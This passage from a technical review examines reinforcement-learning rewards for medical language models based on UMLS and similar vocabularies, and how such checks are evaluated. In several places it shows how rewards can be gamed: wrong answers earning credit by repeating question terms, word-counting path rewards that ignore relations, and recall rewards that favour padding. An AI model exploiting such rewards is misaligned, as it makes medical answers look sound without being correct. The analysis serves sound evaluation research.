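| Concept | 0.191 | 0.117 | 0.289 |
| Semantic | 0.101 | 0.125 | 0.288 |
| Token and concept | 0.258 | 0.138 | 0.301 |
| All three | 0.271 | 0.157 | 0.319 |

On MIMIC-CXR, adding the concept reward to the token reward raised ROUGE-L from 0.192 to 0.258. But ROUGE-L is part of the concept reward, so training on that reward should raise ROUGE-L whether or not the reports become more accurate. The ablation adds all parts of the concept reward at once, so the improvement could come entirely from the ROUGE-L and METEOR parts rather than the list of terms.

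RaTEScore, which compares medical entities and accounts for synonyms and negation, was not part of the reward. On MIMIC-CXR the trained model scored 0.544, compared with 0.532 for the best of the other models, and it led by 0.016 and 0.002 on the other two collections. These results are respectable for a small model, since some of the other models have 7 to 27 billion parameters. However, the comparisons are between entire systems, and the ablation doesn't include RaTEScore.

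On reports from PadChest, a collection not used in training, Wang and colleagues' table lists RaTEScores of 0.371 for HiMed-RL, 0.348 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.331 for Lingshu. HiMed-RL's gain over the second-best model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is therefore 6.6%. Wang and colleagues report it as 12.1%, which is the gain over Lingshu. The abstract of their 2026 conference version gives 10.8%.

### MedFact-R1: points for terms in the question

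Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MEDFACT-R1*, trained a model of the same size to answer yes-or-no questions about medical images. They first fine-tuned it on answers produced by another system, then used GRPO with four rewards:

- Accuracy: 1 if the yes or no matches the other system's answer, and 0 otherwise.
- Format: 1 if the reasoning and the answer are between the right tags.
- Fact: 0.2 for each medical concept from the question that appears in the response, counted once.
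- Consistency: 1 if GPT-4 judges that the reasoning supports the answer, and −0.5 otherwise.

GPT-4 chooses the concepts by reading the question. In Li and colleagues' example, the question is whether a chest radiograph shows signs of lung infection or congestion, and the concepts are "lung infection", "congestion" and "chest radiography". Suppose the correct answer is no, every response has the right format, and GPT-4 finds each one consistent. The rewards are as follows, before Li and colleagues rescale the total.

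| Response | Accuracy | Format | Fact | Consistency | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No: chest radiography shows no lung infection or congestion | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 3.6 |
| No: the lungs look clear | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Yes: chest radiography shows lung infection and congestion | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Yes: the lungs look cloudy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |

The wrong answer in the third row gets all the fact points by repeating the question. It still scores below both correct answers, because its three concepts are worth only 0.6 and the accuracy reward for a correct answer is 1. A question would need five concepts for the fact points to make up for a wrong answer. The consistency reward doesn't help here, because the reasoning is wrong in the same way as the answer, but it does penalise a response that describes clear lungs and then answers yes.

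The accuracy reward can't help when all six responses the model samples for a question give the same wrong answer, because they all score the same on accuracy. If they also tie on format and consistency, only the fact points differ, and training will favour the responses that repeat the most terms.

On IU-Xray, Li and colleagues measured the F1 of the yes-or-no answers, which is unrelated to concept F1.

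| Training | Accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 87.45 | 79.88 |
| Fine-tuning, then accuracy and format rewards | 94.84 | 90.44 |
| The same, with the fact reward | 96.77 | 93.99 |
| The same, with the fact and consistency rewards | 97.63 | 95.55 |

Adding the fact reward raised F1 from 90.44 to 93.99, which corresponds to about 50 more correct answers out of 2,573. This is better evidence than HiMed-RL's ablation, because repeating a term can't correct a wrong yes-or-no answer. It is unclear why the reward helped. Li and colleagues say it adds medical terminology to the responses, but that alone wouldn't make the answers more accurate. Perhaps a model that has to name each finding is more likely to look for it in the image. If so, a reward for repeating any of the question's main words might work as well, but Li and colleagues didn't test one. They also don't report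 how much the results vary between training runs.

### Testing on the metric used as the reward

When a model scores higher on the metric it was trained on, its reports may have improved, or it may have learned what the metric overlooks. We can't tell which from the score alone. Miura and colleagues observed that the model trained on a given metric scored best on it, which we would expect in either case.

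Researchers still commonly use the same tool to train a model and to test it. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, report a CheXbert F1 of 0.516 on MIMIC-CXR as their main result. CheXbert F1 was also the main part of their reward, and they used CheXbert to choose the training examples and to decide which words in each report should count most. If CheXbert misreads a phrase as a sign of pneumonia, the model can learn to use that phrase, and the test will count it as a correct diagnosis.

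A metric kept out of training is a better test, provided that it doesn't share the reward's weaknesses. Gundersen and colleagues kept GREEN out of the reward, but they caution that longer reports can get higher GREEN scores, which may have raised the scores of the models trained on BERTScore and GLEU. Length can't explain the gain from training on RadCliQ, because those reports became shorter while GREEN rose from 29.1 to 32.7.

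Liu and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, used RaTEScore as an outside test, since neither model was trained on it. But RaTEScore compares entities, as their rewards do, and in *EditGRPO* a model trained on RaTEScore and RadGraph became worse at naming conditions. A higher RaTEScore is therefore weak evidence of better diagnoses. The radiologists' ratings that Liu and colleagues collected are more convincing.

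### What a controlled vocabulary would change

The table compares these rewards with the UMLS concept F1 that Tanna and Jindal used. It covers only the part of each reward that counts terms.

| Reward | Source of the terms | Uses a reference? | Penalises extra terms? | Independent test metric? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| factENT | Entity recogniser | Yes | Yes | Yes, CheXbert |
| RadGraph rewards | Recogniser trained on radiologists' labels | Yes | Yes | Yes, CheXbert |
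| HiMed-RL bonus | Fixed list | No | No, but it has a cap | RaTEScore for the whole system, but not in the ablation |
| MedFact-R1 fact reward | GPT-4's reading of the question | No | No, but other terms earn nothing | Yes, yes-or-no answers |
| UMLS concept F1 | scispaCy and UMLS | Yes | Yes | Partly, since token F1 uses the same reference |

Linking the terms to UMLS would let factENT match "cardiomegaly" with "enlarged heart" and let HiMed-RL recognise synonyms of its listed terms. It would not make HiMed-RL's bonus depend on the patient, or stop MedFact-R1 from giving points to a wrong answer that repeats the question. Both weaknesses come from leaving out the reference, which a UMLS concept identifier can't replace. Linking also wouldn't add the labels for absent and uncertain findings that RadGraph provides.

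None of these studies trained the same model with and without linking. Linking would probably help little for chest X-rays, because rewards based on shared word sequences already work well there. Synonyms should matter more when the model and the author of the reference choose their words freely, as in answers to patients' questions.

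## Training with relations and paths from UMLS

A set of UMLS concepts doesn't record how the concepts are connected, which is why "pulmonary embolism caused by heparin" got full marks when scored against "heparin for pulmonary embolism". Two research groups have trained models on paths through the UMLS graph, which include these connections, hoping to teach the models to reason from one medical fact to the next. One group found that models became good at judging paths but no better at diagnosis. The other reported that a path reward raised accuracy by almost eight points, but the published formula for that reward counts words and does not check relations.

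### Judging whether a path leads to the diagnosis

In *Brittleness and Promise* (2025), Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues trained models to recognise a good path instead of writing one. They reasoned that checking a solution is often easier than finding it.

The data were daily progress notes on intensive-care patients, for whom physicians had listed the diagnoses. QuickUMLS found the medical concepts in each note. From each concept, a program followed every path of up to two steps, or "hops", through UMLS, using 107 relations that physicians had selected as relevant to diagnosis. The program labelled a path valid if it ended at one of the patient's recorded diagnoses and invalid otherwise. This gave 27,535 training examples from 326 notes.

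The label depends only on where the path ends, so the steps in between don't have to make medical sense. One valid path in the paper runs from "elevated K" (high potassium) through "chronic kidney disease (SMQ)" to "K excess". An SMQ is a list of terms for finding related cases in drug-safety databases. The path connects two names for high potassium because both are on the same list, and it doesn't explain why the patient's potassium is high. A path also counts as invalid if it ends at a disease that the patient has but the physicians did not record.

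In the main task, the model read a note and ten paths and had to write out the only valid path. GRPO gave a reward of 1 for the right choice and 0 for any other. A separate test gave the model only a note and asked for the diagnoses. Both scores measure shared words.

| Model and training | Choosing the path (ROUGE-1) | Writing the diagnoses (ROUGE-L) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 19.3 | 21.1 |
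| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT on paths, then GRPO | 85.0 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT on paths and explanations, then GRPO | 77.2 | 15.9 |
| Gemma-7B, untrained | 27.0 | 22.5 |
| Gemma-7B, SFT on paths and explanations, then GRPO | 84.4 | 22.2 |

Qwen2.5-7B became much better at choosing paths but much worse at writing diagnoses. Gemma-7B learned to choose paths almost as well, and the quality of its diagnoses stayed about the same. Qwen3-8B improved at both, but its starting score was so low that it probably reflects the form of its answers more than its medical knowledge. Fine-tuning it directly on diagnoses gave a higher score, 22.2.

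Answer format may also explain part of Qwen2.5-7B's decline. A model trained to write paths may keep writing them when asked for a list of diagnoses. Because a path shares few words with such a list, the model's ROUGE-L score would fall even if it had lost no medical knowledge.

GRPO also did not reliably teach the models to judge paths. When they started from plain SFT on the same task, GRPO brought Qwen3-8B only to 20.0 and left Gemma-7B at 17.7, below its untrained score. When the models had first learned to reproduce another model's explanations of why a path was right, GRPO added at most 3.6 points.

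Training on one version of the task also lowered performance on others. After SFT on choosing among ten paths, Qwen2.5-7B's score on choosing between two paths fell from 78.8 to 34.0. Choosing between two should be easier, so the model probably learned the task's format more than what makes a path valid.

### Mixed results on exam questions

Khatwani and colleagues also tested the models on 251 diagnosis questions from MedQA.

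| Model | Untrained | SFT on MedQA | Path training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.7% | 63.3% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2% | 50.6% | 57.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 31.1% | 50.6% | 43.4% |

Qwen2.5-7B answered three more questions correctly than the untrained model. The other two models gained about 30 questions each, well beyond chance, although Gemma-7B would have gained more from training on MedQA itself. For each model, Khatwani and colleagues used the path-trained version that had written the best diagnoses. Apparently none of those versions had been through GRPO, so the gains are evidence for fine-tuning on paths but not for using paths as a reward.

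The same problem affects Khatwani and colleagues' most positive conclusion. When a language model rated the diagnoses and reasoning on a clinical rubric, Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 2.68 to 2.79, while the other two models' averages fell. They credit GRPO for the improvement, but in their table the higher score belongs to a model made by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models.

In a further task, the model saw the start of a path and had to predict the next concept. For the potassium path, it answered "Hyperkalemia", the medical term for high potassium. The expected answer was "K excess", and the scoring program compared strings, so it marked the model wrong. Khatwani and colleagues describe the two terms as synonyms, and CUIs were designed to prevent this kind of mismatch. String matching helps explain why no model in their comparison of task formats scored above 19 at completing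 paths. It doesn't explain the poor transfer from choosing paths, because there the model could copy the wording from the prompt.

### A path reward for multiple-choice questions

Kansal and Jha, at Princeton University, trained a model to answer questions written from paths. They used a method that Dedhia and colleagues had developed on a graph combining the disease part of UMLS with DrugBank, a drug database:

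1. A program picks a concept and follows one to three randomly chosen relations from it.
2. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, turns the path into a short patient case with four answer options.
3. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes out the reasoning with the path in view.
4. Two models check that the answer and reasoning follow from the path, and the program discards questions that either model rejects.

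Kansal and Jha used 19,660 of these questions for SFT and another 5,000 for GRPO. They tested the model on ICD-Bench, a set of 3,675 questions that Dedhia and colleagues had made in the same way. It covers 15 categories of disease, with paths of two to five hops.

The 14-billion-parameter model answered 83.6% of questions correctly, compared with 75.9% for a model trained on all 24,660 training questions by SFT alone, a difference of about 280 correct answers. The gain was 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 on five-hop questions, although training included no path longer than three hops. The model also beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the longest paths, but neither had trained on questions from this graph.

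### What the path reward counts

The total reward is the sum of an outcome reward and a path reward. The outcome reward is +0.1 for the right option and −1 for a wrong one. The path reward, as described earlier, is 1.2 times the coverage plus a bonus of 0.3 for at least two matches. Coverage is the share of the path's words that occur in the model's reasoning:

coverage = |words in the reasoning ∩ words in the path| / |words in the path|

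The path reward is, in effect, word recall against a short list taken from the names of the path's UMLS concepts. It ignores the names of the relations, so a model that reasons from diabetes to kidney disease to anaemia gets the same path reward as one that claims anaemia causes kidney disease, which causes diabetes. The formula doesn't use CUIs either, so "heart attack" earns nothing when the path contains "myocardial infarction".

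The published constants give these totals, assuming no repetition penalty:

| Answer | Outcome reward | Path reward | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, names the whole path | +0.1 | 1.5 | +1.6 |
| Wrong, names the whole path | −1 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Right, names none of the path | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Wrong, names none of the path | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A wrong answer that includes the whole path gets a higher reward than a right answer that includes none of it. This should be rare, because the wrong answer's path reward must be more than 1.1 higher than the right answer's. If both get the 0.3 bonus, their coverage must differ by more than 0.9. The patient case usually mentions part of the path, so most reasoning will match at least two words just by discussing the case.

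The path reward has more influence when the model's answers are all right or all wrong, because it then determines which answer training favours. That is useful only if the path is a good route to the answer. In one ICD-Bench question from Dedhia and colleagues, the path runs from a rare lung disease to pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the lung arteries) and then to nitric oxide, which treats it. Nitric oxide is not among the options, and the correct answer is sildenafil. If a training question had this path, the reward would credit a mention of nitric oxide but not of sildenafil.

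Kansal and Jha give a five-hop example about a 17-year-old girl with bone cancer. The path goes through brain tumours, hydroxycarbamide (another cancer drug) and pregnancy to oxandrolone, a steroid that builds muscle. The model correctly answered that some steroids can harm a fetus, without mentioning brain tumours or hydroxycarbamide. It also wrote that the patient was "not yet of childbearing age", a false statement that neither part of the reward would penalise.

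Such roundabout paths are common. Dedhia and colleagues limited the training questions to three hops because longer paths often follow weak or meaningless relations. For the test, they kept the few long paths they considered meaningful.

An algorithm in Kansal and Jha's appendix describes a stricter reward, in which a program extracts triples from the model's reasoning and verifies them against the path. This check would reject the reversed chain from anaemia to diabetes. But the main text defines the reward by shared words and gives constants only for that version, so the results are best read as evidence about a word-counting reward. Researchers can check the public code to see which version it implements.

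Checking triples would also require usable relations. *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models* (2026) built a graph from UMLS but had to use UMLS's general relation labels wherever a more exact one was missing.

### How much the path reward added

Kansal and Jha compared rewards on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. It scored 65.0% on ICD-Bench before training and 70.9% after SFT. The table shows its accuracy after GRPO, with and without the path reward.

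| Training | Outcome reward only | Outcome and path rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO without SFT, 5,000 questions | 69.4% | 67.5% |
| GRPO without SFT, 10,000 questions | 67.6% | 64.2% |
| GRPO without SFT, 24,660 questions | 70.2% | 68.4% |
| SFT, then GRPO (right 1, wrong 0) | 79.5% | 68.0% |
| SFT, then GRPO (right 0.1, wrong −1) | 79.5% | 82.2% |

After SFT, rewarding only the right option (the outcome reward) raised accuracy by almost 9 points without using the graph. The path reward alone did about as well, reaching 79.3%, even though it doesn't depend on which option the model chooses. Combining the two rewards and penalising wrong answers gave 82.2%, or about 98 more correct answers than the penalised outcome reward alone. In the other four comparisons, adding the path reward lowered accuracy by 2 to 11 points.

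GRPO largely cancels the penalty that Kansal and Jha say explains the difference between the last two rows. The advantage formula subtracts the group's mean reward, so adding the same amount to every reward has no effect. Rewards of 0.1 and −1 therefore train a model in the same way as 1.1 and 0. Compared with the ordinary outcome reward, the penalty only increases the gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 1.1.

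The change matters even less here because Kansal and Jha sampled only two answers per question. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the better answer an advantage of about +1 and the worse one about −1, however far apart their rewards are. The two versions of the combined reward train the model differently only when they rank a pair of answers differently, which requires the wrong answer's path reward to exceed the right answer's by between 1 and 1.1. This difference can hardly explain an increase from 68.0% to 82.2%.

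Either training with the path reward varies greatly from run to run, or the runs differed in some way that the formulas don't include. The two outcome-only runs after SFT, which should be equivalent, scored within three questions of each other, so any instability may be specific to the path reward. Either way, a single 2.7-point gain is weak evidence that the path reward helps. Repeating each run a few times would show whether the gain is real.

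Kansal and Jha also tried a reward for sharing words with Gemini's reasoning and one for "thinking quality". The latter gave half its credit for reasoning longer than 20 characters and the rest for numbered lists and words such as "first" and "therefore". Adding both, for a total of four rewards, lowered accuracy to 55.2%, below the untrained model's.

The 14-billion-parameter result can't settle the question, because Kansal and Jha did not train a model of that size with the outcome reward alone. Their comparison with SFT is also uneven, because SFT changed only a small set of added weights, whereas GRPO changed the whole model. When they restricted GRPO to the added weights on Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 66.8%, lower than after SFT. Some of the 7.7-point gain may therefore come from training more of the model.

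### Training and testing on one graph

The training questions, the path reward and ICD-Bench all come from the same graph, and the same language model wrote the training and test questions. Kansal and Jha describe a strict separation of paths and concepts between training and test in their main text, but they explain in the appendix that they deliberately allowed single concepts and relations to overlap, and most test questions share at least one relation with a training question.

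Overlap between the relations in the training data and the test questions did not seem to help the model. Accuracy was 82.0% on test questions that shared no relation with the training data and 78.4% on those that shared three consecutive relations. This is good evidence that the model did not succeed by memorising relations.

The model may still have learned how Gemini words right answers differently from wrong ones, which would help whether or not the relations overlapped. When Kansal and Jha shuffled the wrong options, accuracy fell by only about one point. But the right answer stayed in the same position and the wording didn't change, so this test would not detect a model that relied on either.

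The model was most accurate on five-hop questions, at 89.3%. Kansal and Jha take this as a sign that the model learned to combine facts. The result may also mean that the number of hops is a poor measure of difficulty. In the bone cancer example, the model could skip most of the path.

An exam from another source would be a better test, but Kansal and Jha do not report one. Dedhia and colleagues did use such an exam to test an earlier model, which was fine-tuned on questions from the same graph without reinforcement learning.

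| Outside test | Before SFT | After SFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | 85.6% | 82.7% |
| PubMedQA | 71.0% | 76.0% |
| MedMCQA | 69.3% | 71.0% |
| Medical part of MMLU | 90.5% | 90.6% |

On ICD-Bench, the same model outperformed other open models by 10 to 20%. The benefit was therefore much smaller and less consistent outside the graph. The graph's limited coverage may be one reason. QA-GNN used similar sources and found no concept in most of MedQA's answer options. A path reward might transfer better than fine-tuning, but these results give no particular reason to expect it.

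### Rewards that do check relations

Newer designs compare whole claims or relations. None of the three below uses UMLS, so they are evidence about checking relations in general.

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Lung-R1*, built a graph of lung medicine with 59,038 concepts and 164,308 relations, using a language model and review by clinicians. Their reward is

reward = 0.50 × diagnosis + 0.25 × supported claims + 0.25 × valid relations

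The diagnosis term is a score from 0 to 5 for agreement with the recorded diagnosis, divided by 5. The second term is the share of medical claims in the reasoning that the graph supports, with half credit for partial support. The third is the share of reasoning steps that use a valid type of relation in the right direction, so reversing a cause and its effect lowers the reward.

Unlike Kansal and Jha's coverage, these shares measure precision. Listing more concepts doesn't raise them, and unsupported claims lower them. But one supported claim scores the same as ten, so a model can score well by writing little. A claim can also be true in general but irrelevant to the patient. An answer whose diagnosis scores 1 out of 5 gets a reward of 0.60 if all its claims and relations are valid, while an answer with a fully correct diagnosis but no supported claims or valid relations gets 0.50.

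The reinforcement learning stage made almost no difference to diagnosis. On 300 patient records, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 3.77 out of 5 before fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reasoning drawn from the graph raised this to 4.3575, and reinforcement learning with GRPO raised it to 4.3583. The test used the same scoring rubric as the reward, which should, if anything, have favoured the GRPO-trained model. The number of correct answers on 250 exam questions rose by one. The clearest gain was on open questions about lung medicine, from 4.30 to 4.42 out of 5. The graph may well have been useful, but mainly as a source of training examples.

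*CheXPO-v2* (Liang, An and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to answer questions about chest X-rays. Software extracts terms and relations, such as "effusion, located at, pleural", from the model's reasoning and compares them with those in reference reasoning, which GPT-4o wrote from the radiologist's report and the known answer. The reward is 1 for the right answer, plus half the Jaccard score for terms and half the score for relations. The Jaccard score is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both.

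| Reward after SFT | Right answers | Right answers with correct reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.2% | 44.0% |
| Answer only | 80.5% | 41.5% |
| Answer, terms and relations (precision) | 80.7% | 42.3% |
| Answer, terms and relations (recall) | 78.8% | 48.0% |
| Answer, terms and relations (F1) | 80.2% | 45.0% |
| Answer, terms and relations (Jaccard) | 82.8% | 48.7% |

Judging from the percentages, the test had about 600 questions, so the Jaccard version answered about 14 more correctly than the answer-only version, which could easily be due to chance. F1 and the Jaccard score always rank two answers in the same order against the same reference set, yet the F1 version did slightly worse than the answer-only version. Random variation between training runs probably explains at least part of the difference.

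As the last column shows, rewarding only the answer produced more right answers but fewer with correct reasoning. Adding terms and relations to the reward reversed that decline when the program scored them by recall, F1 or Jaccard, but not by precision. GPT-4o judged the reasoning against its own reference text, so the result partly measures resemblance to GPT-4o. It is still the best evidence here that a relation reward can improve reasoning, which an outcome reward neglects. The relations themselves improved little, though. The model left out "effusions, located at, pleural" in 90% of cases after SFT and 88% after the full training.

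Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCEG*, also rewarded connected reasoning. For each training question, language models extracted triples from a worked solution and kept those needed to reach the answer. One part of the reward measures the share of reference concepts that the model's reasoning covers, and another measures the share of reference triples it contains. A third counts only the largest group of matching triples that connect with each other. If the reference has five triples and the model states four of them as two separate pairs, it scores 4/5 on the second part but 2/5 on the third. All three parts measure recall, which creates an incentive to pad the reasoning.

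Mu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B. Compared with SFT alone, their training raised its score by 2.4 points on MedQA, which was a training source, and by 1.5 to 2.7 points on three tests that were not. The reward also included the correct answer, so these gains can't be attributed to the graph alone. But they suggest that this kind of training can improve results on unfamiliar exams by a few points.

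### Why one study failed to transfer and the other reported large gains

The simplest explanation is that the two UMLS studies tested different things. Kansal and Jha tested their model only on the kind of question it had trained on. Khatwani and colleagues' comparable result is for path choosing, where Qwen2.5-7B improved from 19 to 85, while their disappointing results came from a new task. If so, both studies show that training on paths greatly improves performance on tasks made from those paths, but only Khatwani and colleagues measured how far the improvement extends.

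The rewards also trained different skills. Khatwani and colleagues rewarded a model for selecting a path from a list, so it never practised writing a diagnosis. Kansal and Jha rewarded the model for choosing the right medical answer, and that reward accounts for most of their gain on Qwen3-8B. Model size is less likely to explain the difference in results, since both groups used Qwen3-8B.

Kansal and Jha attribute the poor transfer to the lack of a curriculum that teaches single facts before combinations of them. Fonseka and Jha (2026) provide some support for this in *Repair Before Reinforce*, a follow-up from the same laboratory. They built graphs about diabetes and gastroparesis (slow emptying of the stomach) from medical texts. After SFT, they looked for single facts that the model still got wrong, trained it further on those, and removed faulty triples from the graph. GRPO then produced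 larger and steadier gains on three- to five-hop questions than without this repair.

The result is plausible because a model can hardly combine facts that it doesn't know, and it helps explain why a path reward works better on some models than on others. But Fonseka and Jha again drew the training and test questions for each disease from the same graph, so their experiment doesn't show whether the benefit extends to other medical questions.

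The quality of the paths probably matters too. Khatwani and colleagues accepted any path that reached the diagnosis within two hops, including the one through a drug-safety list. Kansal and Jha used questions that two language models had checked against the path. The studies also used different parts of UMLS, which makes them harder to compare. This problem is common. Zeng and colleagues found that others could recover how the system linked the text, selected relations and supplied them to the model for only 6 of 11 UMLS systems with public code.

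Two experiments would separate these explanations. Researchers could compare Kansal and Jha's model on MedQA with one trained with the outcome reward alone, to see whether the path reward helps outside the graph. They could also repeat the training but swap each question's path for one from a different question about the same disease. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain would be coming from the model using more medical words, not from the relations in UMLS.

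## Checking finished answers against a vocabulary

A vocabulary can also help check a model's finished answers without any training. The MedCAT detector in the summarisation study checked summaries this way before its flags became training data.

The check usually has four steps:

1. Software finds the medical terms in the answer, or a language model splits the answer into claims such as "heparin treats pulmonary embolism".
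2. An entity linker gives each term a CUI.
3. The program looks for the concepts in a source text, such as the patient's record, or looks for the claimed relation in UMLS.
4. It flags what it can't find, rejects the answer, or asks the model to revise it.

Looking up a term in an ontology can confirm that the term exists, but not that a claim using it is true. *From knowledge generation to knowledge verification* therefore tested ChatGPT's output in two stages. It looked up disease, drug, symptom and gene names in ontologies, then searched the medical literature for the links between them.

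A check can raise false alarms and miss real errors. Suppose the record shows that doctors stopped heparin because of low platelets. If the answer has "UFH" instead of "heparin" and the linker doesn't recognise the abbreviation, the program flags a correct statement. If the answer has "started" instead of "stopped", the program misses the error because all the answer's concepts are in the record.

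False alarms can outnumber real ones even when a check is fairly accurate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 statements are wrong, and the check catches 16 of them but also flags 10% of the correct ones. It then raises 114 alarms, of which 98 are false.

### ChatCT and its 49 false alarms

Baluguri and Anderson (2026), in *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols*, tested ChatCT, a GPT-4 system that drafts entries for ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials. ChatCT works from a trial's protocol, the document that sets out how the trial will run. For each part of an entry, it retrieves ten passages from the protocol and writes from them. scispaCy then extracts concepts from the draft and the passages, and the program flags any concept in the draft with no match in the passages.

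The drafts for 29 trials contained 1,368 concepts. The program matched 1,319 of them (96.4%) and flagged the other 49. Baluguri and Anderson reviewed the 49 by hand and found support for all of them in the passages, so every flag was wrong. In some cases the program had missed a direct match, and in others the draft used a synonym or a broader term. For example, one draft said "kidney disease" where the passage mentioned kidney infection, kidney damage and inflammation of the kidney.

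The "kidney disease" case is debatable. A kidney infection is a kidney disease, but a trial for people with kidney infections is not a trial for kidney disease in general. Baluguri and Anderson acknowledge that their review did not address such distinctions.

The 1,319 matched concepts were not reviewed, so the number of missed errors is unknown. A draft that assigned the drug to the wrong group of patients, or presented a secondary outcome as the main one, could still match on every concept.

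The high match rate probably also reflects how closely GPT-4 followed the wording of the passages. When Baluguri and Anderson applied the same measure to the official entries, which people had written, an average of only 30.9% of concepts matched, so the program would have flagged about seven in ten if used as a check. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human writers, who may have drawn on parts of the protocol that ChatCT didn't retrieve. Still, the check may flag many more concepts in paraphrased text than in copied text.

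Measuring missed errors requires reviewing statements that passed. *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* manually reviewed random samples of both flagged and unflagged claims from CIViC, a database of cancer gene variants. A few hundred statements can be enough. If reviewers find no errors in 300 randomly chosen statements that passed, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate among passing statements is below 1%.

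### Why absence from UMLS doesn't make a claim false

If there is no source document, the program can look for the claimed relation in UMLS itself. But a relation may be missing because it is false or because no source vocabulary recorded it.

In *Semantic Deep Learning* (2020), Arguello Casteleiro, Des Diz and colleagues generated candidate treatments for ten common diseases from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers based on the contexts they occur in. Experts then kept any candidate in the broad category of treatment, including terms as vague as "pharmaceutical preparations". Of the resulting 569 pairs of a disease and a possible treatment, only 68 (12%) appeared in the relations table of the first UMLS release of 2019. The 12% doesn't measure how many known treatments UMLS covers, because many of the pairs weren't treatments that work.

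The researchers compared 408 of the pairs with the medical literature and found evidence of a therapeutic effect for 190. Another 52 had unwanted effects, 94 were only loosely related, and the rest were uncertain, experimental, too general or only one component of a treatment. The UMLS table contained 59 of the 408 pairs. Even if all 59 were among the 190 supported pairs, a program that treated absence from the table as an error would have wrongly flagged the other 131 (69%), although the diseases included asthma, epilepsy and heart failure.

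Newer figures also suggest large gaps, though none measures coverage directly. *Can LLMs Support Medical Knowledge Imputation?* (2025) counted 14,850 treatment relations in UMLS between 8,542 drugs and 119,458 diseases. Even if every relation concerned a different disease, about 88% of the diseases would have no drug treatment listed. Many of these are probably narrow subtypes of a disease that does have one. The study also merged several databases into a graph with 105,290 treatment relations, but that graph uses different drug and disease codes from UMLS, so dividing one total by the other would not give a coverage rate. *Text-Attributed Knowledge Graph Enrichment with Large Language Models for Medical Concept Representation* (2026) calls UMLS's links between different types of concept incomplete and uneven, including those between procedures and the diagnoses that call for them.

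Developers often widen these gaps by loading only part of UMLS. Zeng and colleagues found that almost all the systems they reviewed used only two of the 23 UMLS tables, and one kept just four relation types. A program may therefore flag a claim that the full UMLS would have confirmed.

Following indirect links can recover some missing relations. Qu and Färber, in *MediEval*, give the example of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. UMLS may not link it directly to the condition, but it records that lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor and that ACE inhibitors treat high blood pressure. A program that follows both links can infer the missing relation.

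The more links a program follows between two concepts, the less a connection between them means. Zeng and colleagues counted how many UMLS concepts they could reach from those in PubMedQA questions. Two steps reached thousands of concepts, and five reached more than a million, over a quarter of all the concepts in UMLS. A program that accepts any path that long will miss many errors, while one that accepts only direct links will flag many correct claims as errors.

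Even a direct link may not show that an answer is correct. A check for the relation "treats" would accept warfarin for pulmonary embolism, although it was the wrong first drug in the earlier example.

### Judging single facts from UMLS

In *Fact or Guesswork?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used UMLS relations to test what language models know. Their Medical Knowledge Judgment dataset (MKJ) contains 3,000 statements for a model to mark true or false. Each true statement expresses one UMLS relation, such as a drug being contraindicated for a disease. A program makes three false versions of each true statement by replacing the second concept with randomly chosen ones of the same semantic type. One false statement is that a multivitamin tablet contains Lipitor, a cholesterol drug.

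The program checks the false statements only against the researchers' own collection of UMLS facts and assumes that any statement missing from it is false. That assumption is fairly safe here, because a given drug rarely treats a randomly chosen disease. But the claims a language model writes usually sound plausible, so their absence from UMLS is much weaker evidence that they are false.

The table shows average accuracy for some of the models, with a program that always answers "false" added for comparison.

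| Model | All statements | True statements | False statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers "false" | 0.75 | 0 | 1.00 |
| GPT models | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Claude 3 models | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 models | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| MeLLaMA-13B, a medical model | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The Llama models did worse overall than a program with no medical knowledge. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would do.

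Accuracy also varied by concept type, from 93% for clinical drugs to 41% for signs and symptoms, which included rare ones such as fainting on swallowing. Looking up facts should help most with rare concepts, but entity linkers also make the most errors on them.

Li and colleagues then let the models consult the collection of UMLS facts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 84.75% to 96.5% overall, and from 64% to 99% on true statements. The test was a best case for a vocabulary, because the collection contained the fact behind every true statement.

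### MediEval: medical truth and support in the record

A statement can be medically correct but not true of a particular patient. Qu and Färber built MediEval to test both kinds of accuracy, with 37,144 samples from 2,015 hospital admissions. They used UMLS, SNOMED CT and RxNorm to convert the diagnosis, procedure and drug codes in each record to CUIs, and looked for relations of up to three steps between the CUIs. They made four kinds of statement from each relation.

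Their examples concern acid reflux. Suppose a patient takes omeprazole for reflux and atenolol for high blood pressure.

| Statement | Medically true? | Both concepts in the record? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omeprazole treats reflux | Yes | Yes |
| Aluminium hydroxide treats reflux | Yes | No |
| Atenolol treats reflux | No | Yes |
| Insulin treats reflux | No | No |

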